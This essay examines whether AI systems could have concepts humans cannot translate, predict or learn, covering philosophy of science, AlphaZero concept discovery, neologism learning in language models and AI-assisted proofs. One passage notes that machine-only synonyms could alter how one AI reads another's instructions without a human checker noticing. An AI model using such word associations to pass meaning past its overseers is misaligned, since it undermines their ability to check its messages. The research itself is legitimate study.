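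Partial failure of translation is easier to imagine. Davidson's example is a friend who sees a ketch, a kind of sailing boat, and says "Look at that handsome yawl". The friend may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or may use the word "yawl" differently. If the friend had a good view, the second explanation is more likely. Davidson says listeners can interpret a speaker only if they assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. They then have to decide whether each remaining oddity comes from a difference in belief or in concepts, and no evidence can settle the question. He concludes that nobody could ever be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts.

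Davidson's argument gives the second camp a good reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence's thoughts would be wholly untranslatable. But the first camp's position only requires that translation fail in part. A superintelligence might discuss most subjects with people in fluent English and still have some concepts that people couldn't express. Davidson accepts that small failures of translation make sense when most translation succeeds, and Kuhn's later version of incommensurability requires only such failures. A small failure could matter a lot if it concerned what the system was trying to do.

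Kuhn also argues that people can learn a language without being able to translate it. He is arguing against the philosopher W. V. Quine, whom Davidson follows on interpretation. Some passages in Aristotle's physics seem absurd to modern readers, partly because the word usually translated as "motion" covers any change with two end points, including an acorn's growth into an oak. A historian can learn to use the word as Aristotle did without finding an English equivalent. Kuhn thinks that, with enough imagination and effort, people can understand anything that someone can say in another language. This supports the second camp's claim that people can extend their concepts. But his evidence comes from human languages, so it can't show how much people could learn from a machine.

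### Learning backwards and forwards

Davidson mentions in passing that he will ignore possible asymmetries in translation. Kuhn thinks translation between old and new theories can fail in both directions, but later scientists can still learn an earlier theory from texts and examples. Earlier scientists couldn't learn a later theory because nobody had yet thought of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes Kuhn's later view that scientists can make and understand certain statements only after someone has introduced the theory those statements belong to. The statements would be nonsense in the older vocabulary.

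This may be too strong. In 1700, someone could have said in existing words that water was made of two kinds of air. But chemists thought water was an element, and they had no way to tell which kinds of air the speaker meant. They could have repeated the statement, but until they knew more chemistry, they couldn't have used it to work out that one of these airs would burn and produce water.

Earlier chemists could have learned about oxygen if someone had taught them, just as the doctor in 1700 could have learned what a virus is. Lavoisier had no such teacher. He learned chemistry when phlogiston was the standard theory, and still developed a replacement. Kuhn thinks scientists do this partly through metaphor, by using existing words in new ways. Priestley never accepted the new theory, but he understood it well enough to publish arguments against it until shortly before his death in 1804.

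The first camp therefore has good reason to say that people may be unable to predict what a superintelligence would do. Scientists have often failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence, and anyone planning for a superintelligence now could, like a chemist in 1700, be missing a concept that later generations will find obvious. The history of science gives much less support to the claim that people would never understand a superintelligence, because humans invented every theory in that history and other humans learned them. To support this stronger claim, the first camp would need evidence that some machine concepts are much harder for people to learn than any of those theories.

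A superintelligence would be in the later position, so it could learn today's human concepts from what people have written, much as the humans in Conitzer's story could study the ants. But later readers can misread earlier texts. The physicist Max Planck used the term "energy element" in his early papers on radiation. To a reader who knows later physics, it seems to mean an indivisible packet of energy, but Kuhn argues that until 1907 Planck meant only a convenient way of dividing up a continuous range. A superintelligence could likewise misread human instructions by giving familiar words the meanings they have in its own theories.

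## Whether concepts can be foreseen before they exist

In 1700, no chemist could have learned about oxygen from someone else. Whether a chemist could have predicted the concept is a separate question, and some philosophers think such a prediction is logically impossible.

### Popper's argument

Karl Popper opposed what he called historicism, the view that social scientists can discover laws or trends of history and use them to predict its future. He had Marxism in mind above all. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, an essay against basing today's priorities on the very distant future, quotes his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which puts the argument in five steps:

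1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no theory of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore, historicists can't achieve their main aim.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing faster than the food supply. Malthus couldn't have known what farmers would later learn about producing food. McDonough adds that Karl Marx helped make his own prediction fail, because capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and correct them.

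Most of the argument depends on the second step. Popper's short defence of it is that people can't know today what they will know only tomorrow. He also published a longer proof in 1982, crediting an idea of Alan Turing's. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the proof aims to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. The basic difficulty is that a machine that worked out on Monday what it would discover on Friday would have made the discovery on Monday.

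This limits only what predictors can say about themselves. A teacher can often predict what her pupils will understand next year because she already understands it. Similarly, a superintelligence might be able to predict some of the concepts that people would later form, even though people couldn't predict them.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. Similarly, a professor can truthfully tell students that they don't know the answers to the exam questions they can't answer, even if the exam contains none. According to the article, it is still likely that unexpected discoveries will affect history. That makes Popper's conclusion a well-supported generalisation from experience, which is enough to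 worry a planner but doesn't establish how often surprises happen or how large they are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper did accept conditional predictions about society, such as what will happen to prices if a government raises a tax. Scientists can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but human society is neither. The critic Hudelson replies that Popper never showed that laws of social development don't exist or that people couldn't know them.

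### The invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre applies Popper's argument to concepts in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that they have just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it later.

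MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, since predicting it requires stating it. He says "radically" to exclude cases like that of Jules Verne, who wrote about flying machines before anyone had built an aeroplane. Anyone who knew about birds and machines could combine the two ideas, so MacIntyre doesn't count the flying machine as a radically new concept. He also distinguishes predictions made on good grounds from lucky guesses.

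It is hard to say where combining old concepts ends and radical novelty begins. The forecaster could have described a wheel as a round slab that turns on a stick, which also combines familiar things. The two cases may differ because a good description of a wheel gives someone most of what they need to make one, whereas Verne's readers still did not know how to build an aeroplane. If so, MacIntyre's argument is strongest for scientific theories, which people have as soon as they can state them, and weaker for machines that people can specify by their function. Mises Wire mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a television set. People who predict superintelligence also specify it by what it could do.

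MacIntyre's second argument is about mathematics. He imagines a program that could pick out some of the unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. He thinks the program would need a general procedure for telling which formulas are provable, and the logician Alonzo Church showed that arithmetic has no such procedure. But Church's result rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every formula. A program that has to identify only some provable formulas could search for proofs and list the formulas it proves. Church's result also doesn't stop anyone from estimating the odds that mathematicians will solve a problem by a certain date.

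### What people can still predict

*The problem of future knowledge* (Rescher, 2012) distinguishes predicting that people will make a discovery from predicting what it will be. Physicists have no accepted theory that combines quantum mechanics with general relativity. We can reasonably expect them to find one, but nobody can say what the theory will be without already having it.

Forecasters therefore have to give up detail to gain confidence. Rescher's example is a tree that looks about 25 feet tall. An observer can be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet tall, and completely sure that it is between an inch and 100 yards, but the second estimate is useless to someone choosing a ladder. The prediction that people will form new concepts about AI is likewise very likely to be true but too vague to be useful.

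Forecasters can sometimes say roughly when a discovery will come. *Progression of the Inevitable* lists many discoveries that several people made independently. For example, three mathematicians came up with logarithms, and two astronomers predicted Neptune in the same year. Coincidences like these suggest that a discovery becomes likely once the necessary tools and earlier ideas are available, and an observer might notice when they are. But this is much easier to see afterwards. A list of simultaneous discoveries also leaves out ideas that people could have had long before they did, such as evolvability.

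The effects of a discovery can be predictable too. A doctor can say that a cure for malaria would save many lives without knowing how it would work. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995) cites a defence of social prediction by Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger that depends on the type of future knowledge involved. The type does seem to matter, since a cure solves a problem that people have already described. The effects of a discovery are harder to predict when it gives people new things to want. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* reports an argument that people can't foresee future innovations in goods and services, even in principle.

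Rescher thinks that the most important discoveries tend to be the least predictable, and that experts are poor at judging them. After the chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs, the Nobel prizewinner Robert Millikan said the atom was very unlikely to contain much usable energy. Millikan understood the words Soddy had used to describe the possibility, so he had the concepts he needed but was wrong about a fact.

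We also cannot measure how many concepts are still missing. According to Rescher, geologists can estimate how much oil is undiscovered because they know the size of the earth, but nobody knows how much there is to know.

### Alternatives that nobody considered

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues from history, whereas Popper and MacIntyre rely mainly on logic. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he points out that scientists often argue for a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. He calls these unconceived alternatives, and concludes that today's scientists are probably missing some too. Popper's argument allows this prediction because Stanford doesn't say what the missing theories are.

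Stanford's main cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. In 1868, Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this view, a girl has her mother's nose because the mother's nose supplied some of the particles. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton transfused blood between rabbits of different colours to see whether the particles would affect their young, and found no effect. Galton came to think that parents and children are alike because both develop from the same inherited material, as two cakes are alike if they come from one recipe. Stanford argues that Darwin had never considered such a common cause. When Galton sent him an essay explaining it, Darwin replied that it was extremely difficult to understand.

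Stanford finds similar oversights in Galton's own theory and in August Weismann's. In the 1890s, Weismann thought that an embryo divides up its hereditary material as it grows, so that a muscle cell ends up with only the part that makes muscle. According to Stanford, Weismann overlooked the possibility that each cell keeps all of the material and uses some of it, which is what most cells do.

Weismann already had the words to say that each cell keeps all of the hereditary material. His concepts allowed that thought, but he missed it. The second camp can fairly say that people often fail to foresee things for reasons unrelated to the limits of their concepts, but that doesn't make the failures any less likely.

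One reply from Stanford's critics is that an individual's oversight matters less if colleagues correct it. By 1894, for instance, the biologist Oscar Hertwig was arguing that every cell receives all of the hereditary material. But scientists as a group don't always do so well. Mercury's orbit puzzled astronomers for more than half a century.

The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty argues that a theory no one has thought of yet doesn't undermine the parts of a present theory that it would keep. For example, Galton, Weismann and modern biologists all agree that parents pass on some hereditary material. This is a good reply for anyone deciding which beliefs to trust, provided they can tell in advance which parts will last.

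Critics also say that modern science searches more widely. Ludwig Fahrbach points out that scientific work has grown exponentially, so scientists have done most of it recently. If output doubles every 20 years, they have done seven-eighths of it in the last 60 years (1 − (½)³ = 0.875). Theories that have survived this much testing may be less likely to be overturned than Darwin's theory of heredity was. Stanford replied in 2015 that peer review and large research grants have made scientists more cautious, and that more people searching in the same places won't necessarily find more alternatives. Settling this would require evidence about how varied scientists' ideas are, as well as how many scientists there are.

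The reply helps less with superintelligence, because nobody has been able to test a theory of superintelligence on a superintelligence. Biologists could test Darwin's theory on rabbits, and they have since tested its successors on many other organisms.

### Gallium and argon

Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, published in 1869, led to excellent predictions but also missed something large. He ordered the known elements by atomic weight and grouped those that behaved alike, mainly by how they combined with other elements. This left gaps, and in 1871 he described in detail three elements that he thought would fill them. He called one of them eka-aluminium because it came one place after aluminium in the same group. Four years later, the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered this element, now called gallium.

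| Property | Eka-aluminium, as predicted | Gallium |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | About 68 | 69.7 |
| Density (grams per cubic centimetre) | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Melting point | Low | 30 °C |
| Oxide | Two atoms of the element to three of oxygen | The same |

Lecoq de Boisbaudran's first measurement of the density was 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer one gave 5.9.

The atomic weights of missing elements can be estimated from their neighbours in the periodic table. Zinc has an atomic weight of about 65 and arsenic about 75, and there were two gaps between them. Spacing the missing elements evenly gives 68.3 and 71.7. Mendeleev predicted 68 and 72, and the second element, germanium, turned out to have an atomic weight of 72.6. He did not need a new concept, because chemists already used "element", "atomic weight" and "oxide".

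The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* quotes John Maynard Keynes, who thought that successful predictions impress people for a slightly misleading reason. In his view, someone who proposes a hypothesis in advance usually has some grounds for it in earlier knowledge, and those grounds make it stronger. Mendeleev's grounds were the elements on either side of each gap in the periodic table.

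He had no such reason to expect argon. In the early 1890s, the physicist Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen taken from air was about half a per cent denser than nitrogen made from chemical compounds. In 1894, he and the chemist William Ramsay traced the difference to an unknown gas that makes up nearly 1% of the air. Chemists had missed it partly because they usually identified substances by their reactions, and this gas didn't react with anything. An experiment in 1785 had left Henry Cavendish with a small bubble of it, but he didn't know what it was.

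The periodic table grouped elements by how they combined, so it had no group for argon, which didn't combine at all. Argon's atomic weight of about 40 also put it close to potassium and calcium, where there was no gap. Mendeleev suspected that argon was a form of nitrogen with three atoms in each molecule, which would have a weight of 42. But Ramsay soon isolated helium, another gas that didn't react, and chemists gave the two gases a new column.

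The new column had a gap between helium and argon. In 1897, Ramsay predicted that a gas with an atomic weight of about 20 would fill it. The next year, he and Morris Travers found neon, which has an atomic weight of 20.2. Mendeleev eventually accepted the column and used it to predict two elements lighter than hydrogen, which don't exist. Unlike neon, which had known neighbours on both sides, they would have lain beyond the edge of the table.

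The argon case partly supports both sides. Chemists didn't foresee the noble gas column, although they could have described "an element that doesn't combine" in words they had. Yet they detected argon by weighing gases, which required no new concept, and they revised the periodic table within a few years. The delay did no harm because argon did nothing in the meantime.

### Forecasts about AI

The essay against longtermism uses Popper's distinction between laws and trends to criticise forecasts about AI. A law holds everywhere and always, but a trend can stop. Someone who saw a child grow by one foot in its first year and two in its second might wrongly predict a fifty-foot adult. According to the essay, climate forecasts differ in kind from AI forecasts because climate forecasts rest on physical laws. Max Daniel, a researcher whose comments the essay answers, thinks the difference is one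 of degree. He points out that the harm from climate change also depends on future technology and politics, which nobody can predict from physical laws.

Daniel is right about that, but the physics still gives climate scientists reliable conditional predictions, such as how much warming would follow from a given amount of carbon dioxide. AI forecasters have few predictions as good as these, though their trends can still be useful. MacIntyre cites research finding that sophisticated forecasts of economic growth were less accurate than assuming the average rate of the previous ten years.

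How far these arguments count against a forecast about AI depends on what it claims:

| Subject of the claim | Example | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI will run a large company more profitably than any human manager | Developers meet an obstacle that they didn't expect |
| Timing | This will happen before 2035 | A trend slows down or speeds up |
| Effect | Managers' pay will fall | Companies find new work for managers |
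| What the system is like | The AI will want the company to grow | "Want" doesn't properly describe anything in the system |

People could check the first three claims without understanding how the AI worked. Those claims might be false, but their terms would probably still apply. The last claim, that the system wanted growth, might be neither clearly true nor clearly false if the system pursued growth in most situations but had none of the other features of wanting something. A better description might need a concept that nobody has yet, and Popper and MacIntyre give a good reason why forecasters can't supply it now.

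Vinge's claim that people will have to discard their models is therefore too broad. His own predictions about timing and faster progress didn't require him to know what a superhuman mind would be like.

Claims about capability can also be wrong. A list of tests resembles Mendeleev's table, because developers can predict the next score on an existing test but not the result of one that nobody has thought of. The agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined, for example, did not measure reliability. Mendeleev predicted gallium from known elements on either side of it, but he had known elements on only one side when he predicted elements lighter than hydrogen. Predictions about systems far beyond human ability are more like the second case, because no systems beyond them are known.

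The difference also matters for the design of rules. A law that requires an inspection when an AI passes a certain test depends only on what the system can do. But if a law punishes a company when its AI *intended* to cause harm, a court has to decide what the system is like, and it might not be able to tell from the evidence.

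## Whether machines have concepts people lack, and whether people can learn them

A court deciding what an AI system intended would want evidence from inside the system, and researchers can now provide some. They can record the numbers a neural network computes, look for regularities the network uses, and check whether people use the same ones. A machine concept is a regularity that an AI system represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it.

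### New concepts from a chess program

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and became stronger than any person. It never saw a human game, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many of its internal representations corresponded closely to human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treat a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, which they write as a list of numbers, or vector. They searched in three steps:

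1. AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to guide a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it rejected, and looked for the simplest vector v that satisfied this condition at every step: v · (activity in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activity in the rejected line). They used positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late in training.
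2. A concept had to be teachable. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. A concept had to be new. The researchers kept a vector only if they could reconstruct it better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

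Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived (0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 0.017). One survivor appears in a position where a grandmaster, playing White, made the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop to g5 and retreated it to e3 only after a black pawn advanced to attack it. That advance weakened Black's king, so White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players usually value the queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together, and the sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

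Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the grandmaster had missed a way to combine them. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas belong in which positions, and that AlphaZero lacks these habits. If so, much of the novelty is in the links between concepts, and Benson-Tilsen would call this kind of novelty diasystemic.

The researchers then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, on three or four concepts each. The grandmasters solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words.

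| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept was statistically significant. But the study was so small that it can show only that top players can probably learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, not how many they could learn or whether weaker players could learn any.

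Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. Their results with the early version of AlphaZero give this worry some support, because training it on one concept also improved its play in random positions. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions, and it learned much less. They had no comparison group for the grandmasters, though they could have given some of them puzzles on unrelated concepts before the same final test.

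The study also provides little evidence about whether AlphaZero has concepts that nobody could learn, because the second step would probably have removed them. Many of the rejected vectors may have been useless or already familiar, so the 97.6% isn't an estimate of the share of AlphaZero's concepts that people can't learn.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) offers a theory that would explain why a few examples were enough. Hu measures how hard a concept is to pass on by how much a speaker must say before the listener can reconstruct it. A few examples will teach someone what an avocado is, because speaker and listener live in much the same world. Explaining horses to people who have never seen one takes far longer. Grandmasters and AlphaZero share a lot of experience of chess positions. People share much less with an image classifier that responds to features they can't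 see, so its concepts might take much more explanation to learn.

### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need neologisms, or new words, for machine concepts and for human concepts that machines don't share. They assume that people and machines group things differently, and think familiar words hide this. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a unit in a neural network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the neuron's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

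They answer four objections:

- Machines will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the overlap may have grown while machines were catching up with people, but that superhuman machines will probably widen the gap.
- Existing words are enough. They accept that this may be true in principle, but reply that long descriptions are impractical. Without the word "house", for example, nobody could form "courthouse".
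- Researchers should map every circuit in a model. Biologists have mapped all the connections in a small worm's nervous system, and this wasn't enough to understand the worm.
- The best explanation is an exact one with no abstraction. They ask what level of detail would count as exact, since nobody wants to explain an AI atom by atom.

Accepting the reply about existing words means accepting much of what the title denies. If people can describe every machine concept in words they have, they can understand AI in their existing vocabulary, though slowly. The second camp also expects people to name new things as they encounter them, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how urgently people need new names.

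In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tried to learn what Gemma, a small language model from Google, rates as a good answer. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between the best and the worst. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" the new word, and refused when asked for one that was "extremely not" the new word. Refusals were often the answers that Gemma had scored lowest. The effect was modest, with average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, but the researchers learned something about Gemma's standard of quality by using the new word.

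### How a model learns a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or part of a word in its vocabulary. The researchers added one new word, gave it the embedding of an unrelated word as a starting point, and trained only that new embedding. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the new word.

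If the new word were "blick", each training question would end with "Give me a blick answer". The researchers pair every question with a chosen answer that shows the behaviour they want and a rejected answer typical of the model. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which has two parts. One falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and the other falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely than it was before training.

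They trained words for seven behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, using 700 questions, and tested them on 100 others. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed:

gap closed = (result with the new word − usual result) ÷ (result in the training examples − usual result)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words, and the training examples of short answers averaged 90. The new word for short answers closed 105% of this gap, cutting Gemma's answers to about 55 words.

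The researchers also asked Gemma what each new word meant, although they had never given it a definition. It described answers of the "wrong" kind as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions and the single-word synonyms Gemma suggested, they put each into a prompt in place of the new word and measured the effect.

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym |
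|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, which is good evidence that existing words are enough. But a stronger model, Gemini, wrote the descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word. Those answers could both describe the behaviour and display it, so Gemini may sometimes have worked out the meaning from how Gemma wrote. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like". The seven behaviours were also already human concepts, so it isn't surprising that human words could describe them.

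Another of their experiments used something closer to a machine concept. They trained a new word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, a quality few people could define. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, against 28% when it was given five examples in the prompt instead. People could use the word to get such answers without knowing what the answers have in common, much as Putnam can talk about elms.

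Gemma could process its new words as input but could not produce them as output. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a way to train a word for both, and uses it to deal with unwanted traits. Developers first train a word to stand for the trait. They then use that word as a standing instruction while training the model on other material, and remove the word before release. They hope the model will associate the trait with the word and not show the trait once the word is gone.

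### A synonym that only machines share

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word it had learned for one-sentence answers. One was "lack", which seemed to them to have little to do with brevity. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, even though Gemini had not learned the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Another is "unrivaled", which made Gemma more flattering.

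Another of Gemma's suggestions, "record", made no difference, so not just any odd noun shortens an answer. But both models come from Google, and similar training may explain why they share this use of "lack". The researchers also didn't test people, who might likewise guess that "a lack answer" should leave things out.

People might not guess that a machine connects the word "lack" with brevity, but they already have the concept of brevity. The example is therefore evidence that machines connect words and concepts differently from people, but not that machines have a concept people don't. The difference could matter when a person checks the instructions that one AI sends another, because the person might not realize how a familiar word affects the second AI.

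Models can also have trouble with new words that people coin. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that replacing one word with a new near-synonym nearly halved the quality of machine translation.

### Whether models converge on human concepts

Researchers have studied the objection that machines will come to share human concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, pictures, texts and brain activity all reflect the same underlying reality, so good models of any of them should end up alike. If brains share the representation that models converge on, better models should also resemble brains more closely.

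A common test compares which items two models place closest to a given item. Suppose a vision model places a photograph of a dog closest to photographs of a wolf and a fox. If a language model places the dog's caption closest to the captions of the wolf and fox photographs, the dog has the same neighbours in both models.

By 2026, there was plenty of evidence that AI models' representations converge in some respect, but researchers disagreed about which. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence "overwhelming", even for similarity with the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models come to agree only about which items are neighbours, meaning close together in the representation. After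 a correction for chance, agreement about neighbours still grew with model size, but a measure of overall similarity mostly stopped growing. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction itself could have caused overall similarity to level off, so whether models converge overall remains an open question.

According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), models come to represent the relations across a whole set of items similarly, but the exact distances between items match much less. Similarly, two maps of the London Underground could show the same connections between all the stations but different distances.

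*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that such agreement reflects shared concepts. Language models were most alike in early stages of processing and on the hard problems where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were also more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a scale where 1 means identical structure. Untrained models have learned no concepts from data, so a high score can't by itself show that two models share any.

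*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. If part of a model responds to horses, and also to cows at dusk, that part might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "horse or cow at dusk". Even a perfect match between two models could leave this question open. The article suggests studying how a system uses a representation in its tasks.

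Even if models converged with each other, they would not necessarily converge with people, because two machines can share something that people don't, as Gemma and Gemini may share "lack". Similarity scores are also averages over many items, so a high score can hide differences on some of them. AlphaZero has many human chess concepts, but it also has others that world champions needed to learn.

### The AI proofs of 2026

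Mathematics is a good place to look for new machine concepts because AI systems have recently proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's nontrivial zeros lie on a single line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it came with a four-page note and no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four checks of the code without finding an error and confirmed that it assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

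In one sense, then, the proof has no new concepts, because people could trace every definition in it back to terms Lean already had. But the same is true of most modern mathematics, including ideas that greatly changed how mathematicians think. A more useful question is whether the proof depends on ideas that mathematicians would find unfamiliar.

The best evidence so far is a 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote, with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a certain sum over powers of primes, together with two other estimates. It then reduces the upper bound to thirteen hypotheses, also in classical terms, which it doesn't prove. Familiar concepts are therefore enough to state much of the argument, but it isn't yet clear from the guide whether they are enough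 to explain why the argument works.

Mathematicians say they don't understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts in 2016. Hewitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody yet understood the general concept behind that move, if there was one.

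But Buzzard was speaking only days after the release, and much of the difficulty came from how Alpöge presented the proof. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted making the proof longer because he found big numbers funny, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Rubinstein has since checked a 76,000-line version, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Bad writing had also caused trouble in August, when Alpöge used Claude to write a paper of nearly 100 pages on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described that paper to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written".

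An earlier result by Claude on the zeta function shows how hard it is to say whether an idea is new. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have provided one. Anthropic presented the result as an example of AI extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Both descriptions could be right if Claude's idea was to use old concepts in a new way, as AlphaZero did in its queen sacrifice.

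The proof of VP ≠ VNP is clearer in one respect, because its statement uses only concepts that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1970s, or older ones. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the problem. A square table of numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second has these two values:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, the formulas still differ only in their signs, but computers can find the determinant quickly and nobody knows a quick way to find the permanent. Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications could find the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, where n is the number of rows. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as this, for some positive constant c:

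2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

Any fixed power n^k equals 2^(k × log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k × log n however large k is. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, so the exact number of steps required is still unknown.

The proofs changed what mathematicians know about the permanent without changing what the term means. Their methods might still contain new concepts, but two companies' systems reached the result on the same day, which suggests that the necessary ideas were within reach, as with earlier simultaneous discoveries.

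### Solving problems and inventing concepts

Fanelli (2026) argues in *The Next Fourier Transform* that solving a hard problem differs from a conceptual revolution, which changes how problems are related. In the eighteenth century, mathematicians disagreed about how to describe a vibrating string. D'Alembert used travelling waves, Bernoulli added up pure tones, and Lagrange studied a row of separate masses. Joseph Fourier's later work on heat led to a common language in which mathematicians could connect these descriptions and apply the same methods to other equations, though it did not settle every point in the dispute.

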